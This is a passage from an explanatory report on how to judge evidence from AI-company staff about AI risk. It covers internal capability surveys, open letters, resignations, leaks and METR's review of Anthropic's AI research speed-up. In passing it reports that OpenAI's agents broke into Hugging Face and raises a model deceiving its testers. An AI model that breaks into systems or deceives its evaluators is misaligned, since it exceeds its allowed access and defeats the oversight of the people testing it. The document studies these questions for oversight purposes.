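METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though the survey alone would not have convinced it. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

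### Going back to the people who said yes

Anthropic contacted all five participants who had said that Opus 4.6 was or could soon be a replacement. Several had given other answers that didn't fit with that view. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and others thought it had made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

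Clearing up such contradictions is sensible. A junior researcher has to manage tasks that last for weeks, so a person who thinks the model can't manage such tasks has probably misread the question. Without follow-up, Anthropic would have recorded an answer that the person didn't believe.

Anthropic followed up only with people who had said yes, which can make the result too low even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 30 of 100 staff think a model could replace a researcher and the other 70 don't, and a fifth of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The survey records 38 yeses, of which 24 are correct and 14 are mistaken. If the company corrects only the mistaken yeses, the total falls to 24, because it never contacts the six people who wrongly said no. The result goes from eight too high to six too low.

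Pressure on respondents could lower the figure further. Anthropic could contact the five only because it knew who they were, and a yes had consequences for the company. An engineer who gets a direct message asking her to clarify only that answer may guess what her employer hopes to hear. METR had no reason to think that the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

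The summaries did reveal an error in the reported result. One of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that doesn't show what the person would have answered to the right question. According to METR, 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

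To keep the procedure fair, the company should write down, before sending out the survey, which combinations of answers count as contradictory, including those that cast doubt on a "no." Someone who answers "no" but estimates a 700 percent productivity gain, the highest figure in the Opus 4.6 survey, may also have misread something. The company should then contact everyone who gave contradictory answers, along with a few other respondents chosen at random.

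Someone with no role in the release decision should contact everyone who didn't answer directly, using the same message for all of them. The message should restate the definition and ask for an answer again, without revealing what colleagues said. If a person still doesn't answer directly, the first answer should stand, with a note. The company should publish the first answers, the final answers and the reasons for each change.

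For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the first answers unedited, which is an improvement, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would go down after "a clarifying dialogue". The company had no evidence about what these 18 people meant, and an interviewer who expects answers to move in one direction can easily nudge them that way. Zvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, argued in effect that Anthropic should have asked whether the survey ruled out the model being a replacement, and he thought it didn't. Five yeses out of 18 are indeed weak grounds for ruling that out.

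### One official answering for a whole company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sends developers a questionnaire for its safety rankings. For the summer 2026 edition, it emailed 35 questions to nine companies on 20 April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI had not missed a questionnaire since the first edition.

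All five companies that replied scored higher than all four that didn't, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times. More careful companies may be more willing to answer. Replying also raises a company's score directly, because it is one of the index's 37 indicators and gives the graders more to credit. Z.ai, the lowest scorer that replied, got 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, only just above Alibaba Cloud, the highest scorer that didn't, at 0.87.

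Seven outside experts graded the companies. The institute gave them evidence sheets that combined public documents with the companies' highlighted answers, and let them decide how to weight each indicator. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

A company may also decline to answer a single question. In summer 2025, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) chose "Prefer not to answer" on the first whistleblowing question, and that option skipped the rest of the section. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company had no policy, had a weak one, or objected to a single later question. A separate refusal option for each question would show which ones a company declined to answer.

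The answers that xAI gave in 2025 deserve some trust because they were unflattering, and a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI said that its whistleblowing policy was not public, protected only current employees, offered no anonymous reporting, and required management approval before an investigation could begin.

OpenAI's more favourable answers need closer reading. OpenAI ticked all seven forms of retaliation when asked which ones its policy explicitly prohibited. It then objected to the question's wording and explained that its general ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and pay cuts because the law treats them as retaliation. The general ban may cover them, but it doesn't prohibit them explicitly. A grader who counted only the ticks would credit OpenAI with explicit wording that it didn't claim to have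 in its comment.

OpenAI's completed form is one official account of a company with thousands of staff, however many people helped to fill it in. The legal department knows what the whistleblowing policy covers, but not whether a tester trusts the reporting channel. The institute's findings on Meta show how policy and practice can differ. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute thought the company had undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

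Researchers can use the questionnaire for facts about written policy and then ask staff about the same points. A company could truthfully say that it offers anonymous reporting even if only a fifth of its staff can find the channel, so a survey could ask staff, "If you wanted to report a safety concern anonymously, do you know how you would do it?"

### Staff answers in safety codes and frameworks

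The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers of the most capable models to promote a healthy risk culture. It gives one example of evidence for such a culture as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and are familiar with the company's safety framework.

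The code gives a staff survey only as an example, so a company can sign it without running one. The example also describes a favourable result rather than a sound method, which gives a company a reason to ask "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" rather than "What did you do the last time you had a concern?" A regulator who receives such a result should ask for the questionnaire, the response rate and the answers broken down by job function.

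Some developers interview staff to find risks. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains models, lists in its safety framework interviews with engineers as a source of risk information. Engineers can describe faults that no test was designed to find. But outsiders can judge these interviews only if the company publishes how many engineers it interviewed, which teams they came from, and which of their warnings it rejected.

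### How the Baker Panel studied BP

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that BP set up an independent panel to examine safety management and culture at its five US refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel, which reported in January 2007.

The panel surveyed the refineries' workforce and published the results by site and type of job. It also interviewed people from the refineries and from BP's corporate management, held public meetings nearby, read company documents, and had technical consultants inspect how the refineries managed hazards. If operators said that maintenance was overdue, the panel could check this against other evidence instead of relying on what they or their managers said.

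The results varied widely by job and by site. Managers generally saw safety more favourably than operators and maintenance workers did. The panel concluded that BP had not created a trusting and open environment at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, while the refinery at Cherry Point had a better safety culture. A single average for the company would have hidden both differences, and so would a questionnaire filled in at head office.

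The panel also found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Injuries such as slips and cuts have little to do with whether a tank will overflow. Similarly, an AI developer's staff could report accurately that a model rarely gives offensive answers without knowing whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

An AI developer could commission a similar study, but several things would have to change.

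The developer would have to give up control over publication. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review, although it let METR publish without redactions. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. A panel should insist on this limit before it starts work, and mark every passage the company removes.

Its members would also need access to secrets that rivals would pay for. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set some precedent for this when they gave an outside assessor access to internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

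Job groups would need to be broader. A refinery may employ hundreds of operators, so a table of their answers identifies nobody. A table of answers from the invented company's nine cyberattack testers could identify individuals. The panel could publish results for all safety staff together and describe the testers' problems only in general terms. It would also have to survey contractors, who may not be on the staff list.

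The study would have to be faster than the Baker Panel's, which took more than a year, because AI models change faster than refineries. In 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, for Mythos 5 on 9 June, and for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. A panel that took a year would describe tests of models that the company had already replaced. The study could instead run a ten-minute survey after each major release, keep the core questions the same, and reserve long interviews for teams whose answers had changed.

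Finally, the panel would need to ask about particular failures, since AI staff agree less than refinery workers about what counts as a failure. The panel could compare managers' and engineers' answers to "Could you stop a release if you found that the model had deceived its testers?" but not their answers to "Is safety a priority here?"

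## Reading open letters, resignations and anonymous press sources

The people running a panel like Baker's decide whom to ask. When staff sign a letter, resign in public or talk to a reporter, they select themselves, or an organiser or journalist selects them. Nobody records how many others had the chance to speak and didn't.

Without that number, public statements can't show what share of staff hold a view. They can still establish that the view exists, that a named person holds it, or that someone alleges that an event happened.

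| Statement | Who gets in | Who stays out | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | People who see it in time and accept the wording | Staff who never saw it, dislike one sentence or avoid petitions | At least this many people were willing to sign |
| Public resignation | People upset enough to leave and able to afford it | Worried staff who stay, and anyone who leaves quietly | A named person gives these reasons and makes these allegations |
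| Filmed interview | People the makers know, who don't mind being recognised | Staff who fear their employer or have little to say | How a named person reasons, in some detail |
| Anonymous press source | People who know a reporter or return a reporter's call | Contented staff, who have no story to offer | Somebody the reporter trusts alleges an event or describes a mood |

Journalists sometimes publicly ask for one kind of source. A 2024 TIME article about worried AI staff included an invitation for employees with concerns to contact its author on Signal, so employees without concerns had no reason to write.

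### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and the blogger Simon Willison reports a later count of 1,324.

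Nobody has published how many people were eligible to sign. The 1,324 signatures would represent about 7 percent of 20,000 eligible staff, or about 3 percent of 50,000. Even 50,000 may be too low, because the signers include a content producer at Meta and a security chief who looks after media customers at Google Cloud. If everyone at Google and Meta was eligible, the share is below 1 percent.

Whatever the right total is, the share of staff willing to sign is at least as high as the percentage who signed. If only 5,000 of 20,000 eligible staff had seen the letter by the later count, then 26 percent of those who had the chance to sign did so.

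The percentage doesn't measure agreement either, because the signers wanted different things. They didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. On launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list and 70 comments from signers in *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the key phrase meant.

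A headline such as "1,300 AI workers want to slow down" would therefore misdescribe some of the signers. It would also leave out people who refused to sign because the letter fell short of the immediate ban they wanted. The number of staff who want a slowdown could be higher or lower than the number of signatures.

Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, four of its other co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and OpenAI issued a supporting statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to Fortune (2026), the tools would have to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A company could therefore back the letter without committing to slow down alone. At Anthropic, refusing to sign may have felt more awkward than signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24 percent, withheld their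 names from the public list.

At launch, 533 of the signatures came from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. If Anthropic had 5,000 eligible staff, about 11 percent of them signed. If only Google DeepMind's staff were eligible at Google, and there were 6,000 of them, about 3 percent signed. The gap could mean that Anthropic's staff worry more, that more of them received the link from a colleague, or that they felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed.

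Counting signers by job function would show whether support is concentrated in one team. Suppose 140 of the invented company's 2,000 staff sign, or 7 percent, and that 100 of the 2,000 work in safety. If 60 of the signers work in safety, then 60 percent of the safety team signed but only about 4 percent of everyone else. If only seven do, safety staff signed at the same rate as their colleagues. The public list doesn't allow such a count, because hundreds of signers gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff". The organisers could have asked each signer to choose a function from a short menu and published the totals.

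The job titles on the list do at least show that people outside the safety teams signed, including recruiters, account executives, a labour economist and a company lawyer. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude, also signed. He wrote from first-hand knowledge that the models themselves do more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that this has greatly sped up progress.

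### From Coxon's resignation to the Axios report

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

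Coxon is the best source on his own fears and a good one on the work he did. His account of what colleagues at two companies have or haven't absorbed is less reliable, because he is guessing at their private opinions, and key informants are poor at that.

Two senior colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called him correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. According to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Coxon had said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate only partly supports that claim, because it runs to 2036 and doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is by 2030.

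Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Feynman found the opposite at NASA, where managers estimated the risk to be much lower than engineers did. Marks may be right about AI companies, but the senior people he talks to may mostly work on safety. A survey that sampled staff separately by seniority and job function could test his claim.

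Within days, The New York Times published an account of the reaction inside the companies, which The Irish Times reprinted. The account draws on a dozen employees and gives the number of sources for some of its claims.

- Nine said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.
- Six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development.
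- Two had attended a meeting at which Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

Readers can use these numbers to judge each claim, but not as vote counts. Six out of 12 doesn't mean that half the staff want a pause, and, as with FAR.AI's counts, the other six people didn't necessarily disagree. The claim with only two sources could be the most reliable of the three, since both heard Altman speak.

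David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. According to his essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current framework for catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. He is therefore well placed to compare launches. By thezvi's account, Robinson agreed with other departing staff that the companies weren't careful enough, but he wasn't especially worried about extinction. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

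That last claim is easier to check than Coxon's claim about what colleagues have absorbed. Finding one former airline safety engineer on OpenAI's staff wouldn't prove Robinson wrong, because he spoke only of people he had met, but finding several would weaken his point. Joshua Achiam called the core of the criticism correct and said that Robinson hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Because Achiam still worked at OpenAI, his praise deserves more weight than praise from a friend who had already left.

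On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". Some of them worked outside the two companies, so the number of employees among them may be well below two dozen. Mills does not say what share of employees "many" represents. The headline calls the models too powerful ever to release, which goes further than the article. In the article, some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, and others want companies to stop training new models.

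The disagreement makes the article more useful because it suggests that Mills reached more than one faction, though it doesn't show which is larger. The best support for the article comes from the companies' replies, since neither company had an obvious reason to invent a delay. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, and an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

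Adding up the sources in this coverage would count some people more than once. Hubinger signed the July letter, is named in Nolan's article and in The New York Times, and is evidently the unnamed Anthropic researcher with the 10 percent estimate in Ghaffary's article. Mills quotes him as "Anthropic's alignment lead". Coxon, Marks and Robinson had also signed the letter. Their later statements add detail and conviction, but these people are already counted among its 1,324 signatories.

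### Collections of insiders' accounts

After Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research initially published 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the project's FAQ, as summarised by Smartmania, the makers found participants through their own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety staff are over-represented. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he went on to lead Palisade.

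The speakers' forecasts should not be averaged, given what the makers openly say about how they recruited them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. The makers could also say how many people declined and why ten interviews were not published. If those ten speakers were less worried, the films exaggerate the level of worry even among the 22 people interviewed.

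The films are better at showing how people reason. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. Irving disputed the main premise of the July letter when he spoke to Reuters. He thinks companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. Someone reading a poll that recorded only his 50 percent would count him among the letter's natural supporters and miss the disagreement.

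An earlier report, written in 2024 by the company Gladstone AI for the US State Department, gave less detail about its sources. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published some employees' private concerns without naming them or their companies. One person said that a lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another said that a lab had inadequate measures to contain a highly capable system. Readers couldn't tell whether both people worked at the same lab, or how many of the experts worked at a lab at all.

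Jeremie Harris, one of the Gladstone report's authors, told TIME that the project had served as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. He also said that the people who know most are often the most concerned, much as Marks did two years later. He may have been right, but a project that attracts worried researchers will hear from many well-informed people who are worried and few who are not.

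AIWI collected cases rather than opinions, reviewing more than 70 and publishing 22. Six of the published cases involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous reports to journalists. Several of the named cases have little to do with frontier models, such as one about a Tesla employee and one about Google's planned censored search engine for China.

AIWI found that each of the six named cases led to some change at the company. Researchers can't use this to predict what will happen to the next whistleblower, because AIWI may have picked these cases partly for their results. If none of the other 64 or more cases changed anything, the success rate would be at most 9 percent. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which could reflect worse conduct, bigger disputes or more reporters with contacts there. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to corroborate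 them.

The collection is more useful as a list of allegations to check. One allegation, from April 2025, is that OpenAI cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers examined earlier versions than the ones it released. Test logs and release dates could confirm or refute both claims, whoever the sources were.

### Knowledge, cost and marketing

People who have trained or tested these models know things that outsiders can't, and some of them make financial sacrifices to speak out. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo risked shares worth 85 percent of his family's net worth when he left OpenAI. Nolan reports that Coxon left Anthropic while it was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

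Ghaffary summarises a common objection from sceptics, that leaders who warn of disaster are advertising how capable their products are, presenting themselves as the safest people to build them, or inviting regulation that suits the largest companies. Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher in the Palisade films, partly agrees. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes her telling viewers that they should certainly distrust her because the lab pays her.

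The objection fits executives best. A chief executive who calls the company's next model frighteningly powerful shortly before selling shares benefits if people believe it. The objection also partly fits the July letter, because company leaders signed it. It fits Coxon and Robinson poorly, because saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly" or that a company lacks experienced safety engineers is poor advertising.

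It explains anonymous leaks least well, because companies try to stop them. One of AIWI's cases is a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news articles with internal conversations and work out who could have leaked the information. Such a tool also limits what readers learn, because a careful source will leave out any detail that only a few colleagues know.

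A sincere warning can still help a company's marketing. Mills's sources fear the unreleased models and describe them as far more powerful than anything on sale. Readers can treat these as separate claims. An employee with shares has a reason to keep quiet about a company being unable to control its model, because that claim is damaging. The claim that the model is astonishingly capable needs better support, since it raises the value of those shares.

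Critics of the companies have interests too. Three of the six named people in AIWI's collection went on to found organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and such organisations depend on public concern. Shared networks are a more serious problem than hidden motives, because sincere people who have discussed the same arguments for years may all repeat the same mistake. Palisade's speakers came through the makers' contacts, and both Nanda and Phuong had signed the July letter.

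### Did views change, or only the willingness to voice them?

Far more staff warned of catastrophe in public in September 2026 than a year earlier. The number who speak out is the number of staff multiplied by the share who are worried and by the share of worried staff willing to say so publicly. If 30 percent of the invented company's 2,000 staff are worried and 2 percent of those will speak, the public hears from 12 people. If it later hears from 36, worry could have tripled to 90 percent, willingness to speak could have tripled to 6 percent, or worry could have risen to 45 percent while willingness doubled to 4 percent.

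Some evidence suggests that staff became more willing to voice concerns they already had. An Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues about Coxon's statement, "It's just public-facing now," and another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Most of Field's participants had already named automated AI research as a severe risk in confidential interviews a year earlier. Thezvi calls the autumn a "preference cascade", the kind of sudden dissent that Kuran explained, with Coxon as its tipping point. But more than a thousand staff had signed the July letter six weeks before Coxon resigned, so he can't have started it alone.

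A smaller share of signers stayed anonymous in July 2026 (24 percent) than in 2024, which also suggests greater openness. Six of the 13 people (46 percent) who signed the 2024 letter against confidentiality agreements were anonymous, according to The Hill. The comparison is weak because the 2024 letter had only 13 signers and only the 2026 letter had company leaders' support.

Other evidence points to a real change of mind. Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern, until "eventually it kind of snapped". In his comment on the July letter, Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Robinson wrote that today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months earlier. All three were describing their own past beliefs, which they may misremember.

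Both probably changed. The people who talk most about extinction clearly feared it before Coxon's resignation. The sense that little time is left seems newer, and the events of the summer are an obvious cause.

Asking the same staff the same confidential questions at intervals would give better evidence. If 30 percent say they are worried both before and after a wave of public statements, staff have become more willing to speak publicly. If the figure rises from 30 to 60 percent, either views have changed or people have become more honest even in confidence. Dated forecasts and old chat messages could help tell these apart, because people wrote them without knowing what would happen later. The researcher also has to follow people who leave, because when a worried employee like Coxon resigns, the share of worried staff falls slightly even though nobody has changed their mind.

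The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 allow another test, because they probably made speaking out riskier there than at Google DeepMind. If OpenAI's staff stop speaking out in public while their confidential answers stay the same, fear is the likely reason. AIWI's anonymous survey covers both companies and could provide one round of those answers. But AIWI says it doesn't compare companies, so it may not publish separate results for each.

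## Checking accounts against records and other sources

An employee's account usually mixes what she saw, what she heard and what she concluded, so checking it against records and other sources works best one claim at a time.

The researcher first breaks the account into claims that could each be true or false separately. For each claim, she lists the records and people that could contradict it, including people with a motive to do so. She then asks where each source got its information. Finally, she notes whether each source supports the claim, contradicts it or has nothing on it. Sources with nothing on the claim need their own entry, because otherwise a lack of contradiction can be mistaken for confirmation.

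The sociologist Norman Denzin distinguished four kinds of triangulation in *The Research Act* (1970). Data triangulation compares different people, times or places, such as testers on three launches. In investigator triangulation, two researchers examine the same evidence separately. Theory triangulation tests rival explanations against the evidence, for instance that managers cut a test short to beat a competitor, or that the computers broke down. Method triangulation compares the results of different methods, such as an interview and a log. The log helps most in establishing a date, but the researcher also needs the rival explanations to work out why the date moved.

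In *Mixing Qualitative and Quantitative Methods* (1979), Todd Jick drew on his study of how employees reacted to a merger, for which he used surveys, interviews and company archives. He argued that combining methods works only if the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. He also valued disagreement between methods, because it forces a researcher to look for an explanation she hadn't considered. But he warned that using several methods doesn't help if she is asking the wrong question.

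### Three people and one rumour

People who all heard the same rumour or attended the same company briefing count as one source. For example, suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a test was cut short and that it wasn't, and that a typical employee would say "cut short" 80 percent of the time if it was and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't. One such answer makes the odds 4 to 1 that the test was cut short. Three independent answers make the odds 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), but if all three employees are repeating one colleague's message, the odds are still 4 to 1.

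The researcher rarely knows whether the three people share a single source. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they do, the odds fall from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1. At a 30 percent chance, they fall to about 9 to 1. Asking each person "How did you first hear about this?" can therefore be more useful than finding a fourth person who agrees.

A log can add more evidence than extra witnesses. If a log is right 95 percent of the time and agrees with one employee, the odds that they are right are 4 × 19, or 76 to 1, which is higher than the odds for three independent employees who agree. This assumes that the employee didn't write the log.

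### Did the safety team have enough time?

A tester at the invented company says "the safety team was given too little time to test the model" before the March release. Her sentence contains at least five claims.

| Claim | What could contradict it |
|---|---|
| The team planned 15 working days of tests | The written test plan, or the calendar booking for the computers |
| It got five | Evaluation logs, which give the time and model version of each run |
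| A manager took the other ten away | Messages about the launch date, the manager, or an engineer who knows when the computers were free |
| The team left out tests as a result | A comparison of the plan with the logs |
| The missing tests mattered | The people who designed them, an outside expert, or faults that appeared after release |

The researcher interviews the tester, a product manager and an infrastructure engineer. She also finds two former testers who worked on earlier launches, and reads the model's system card. The product manager knows the launch calendar and the engineer knows the schedule for the computers, so their errors should differ from the tester's. The system card may not be independent of the tester's account, since its testing section could be the tester's summary with some sentences removed.

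| What the researcher finds | What it probably means | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All three staff say five days, and the logs show five | The team got five days, though five may have been enough | Which planned tests it left out |
| All three say five days, but the logs show 15 | They are repeating a rumour, or only the last five days covered the final version | The model version in each log entry |
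| The tester says the time was too short, the product manager says it was ample, and the logs show five days | They may agree on the facts and differ on the standard | What each thinks the tests had to cover |
| All three say the time was ample, but the logs show five days | Better software made the tests faster, staff are afraid to complain, or they never saw the plan | The plan, and whether anyone objected in writing |
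| The logs show five days, and the system card describes "extensive testing" | The two don't conflict, because "extensive" isn't a length of time | The number of days, which the company can supply |
| Former testers remember 15 days, and current testers call five normal | Practice changed, or the former testers remember the official plan | Logs from the earlier launches |
| All three say five days, and no logs exist | Several people make the allegation, perhaps after the same meeting | How each of them first heard it |

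In the second pattern, if the company replaced the model on day 10, the tester had five days with the version it released and is right on the point that matters, which is how long they had with that version. A researcher who counted only the days in the logs would mistakenly conclude that the tester was wrong.

The word "given" also implies that a manager was to blame. If the schedule shows that the computers were down for ten days, the team lost its time to an outage rather than to a manager's decision. The researcher could still report that the company released the model after a third of the planned testing, and ask who decided not to delay the release.

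Records can also be wrong or incomplete. A calendar shows what was planned, so a two-hour review meeting may have lasted ten minutes or never happened. Logs show when a test ran, but not whether anyone read the results. People may write minutes with lawyers or regulators in mind, and leave out objections that an interview would have revealed.

A missing record is evidence only if the event would normally have produced one. If the system card gives the length of every test except the cyberattack test, the researcher should ask why. If it gives no lengths, the gap isn't evidence either way.

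### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Sincere, technically skilled staff with no reason to slant their answers can still be wrong about their own recent work. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

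Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent overall.

The developers supplied both figures. The slowdown showed up in the times they reported for each task, but not in their general impression afterwards. Studies of informants' memory also support relying on concrete reports over general verdicts. But even with a perfect memory, a developer who has done a task with AI can only imagine how long it would have taken without it. METR could estimate that time because it had assigned tasks at random. A tester who says that another week would have revealed a dangerous fault is also imagining something she never saw.

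The trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down today. The tools it tested are long out of date, and 16 people working on open-source projects don't represent the staff of a frontier developer. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), its results were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

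Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who took part told METR (2026) that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and made the tools look less useful than they were. Even an accurate log of the submitted tasks could misrepresent the developers' work as a whole.

METR then surveyed technical workers and published the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the measure. METR found only 3 percent of respondents' answers anomalous enough to remove, but people can be consistently wrong. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, knowing that others had misjudged their productivity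 was enough to change their answers. In the same month, METR cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions as one reason to discount Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR had a chance to compare staff estimates with company records when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, staffing and computing data, and the performance of released and unreleased models.

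The sources gave very different numbers. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (Infobae gives 12 as the top of the range instead of the average, so even two reports of the same poll need checking against the original.)

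The two results could both be right because they measure different things. If AI made 55 percent of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work would take 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 of the original time, or about half. But this only shows that the figures are compatible. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

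The benchmarks also needed interpretation. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read ambiguous data the way they had hoped to.

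Records of output can mislead as badly as polls. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done. He assumed that the code was no wordier than before and that each line was worth as much, which even an exact count of code can't show. He says that others at METR disagree with him.

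METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

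Readers can't repeat most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His argument has some force, since the redacted details concern how to speed up AI research. METR kept the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

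### What auditors could see

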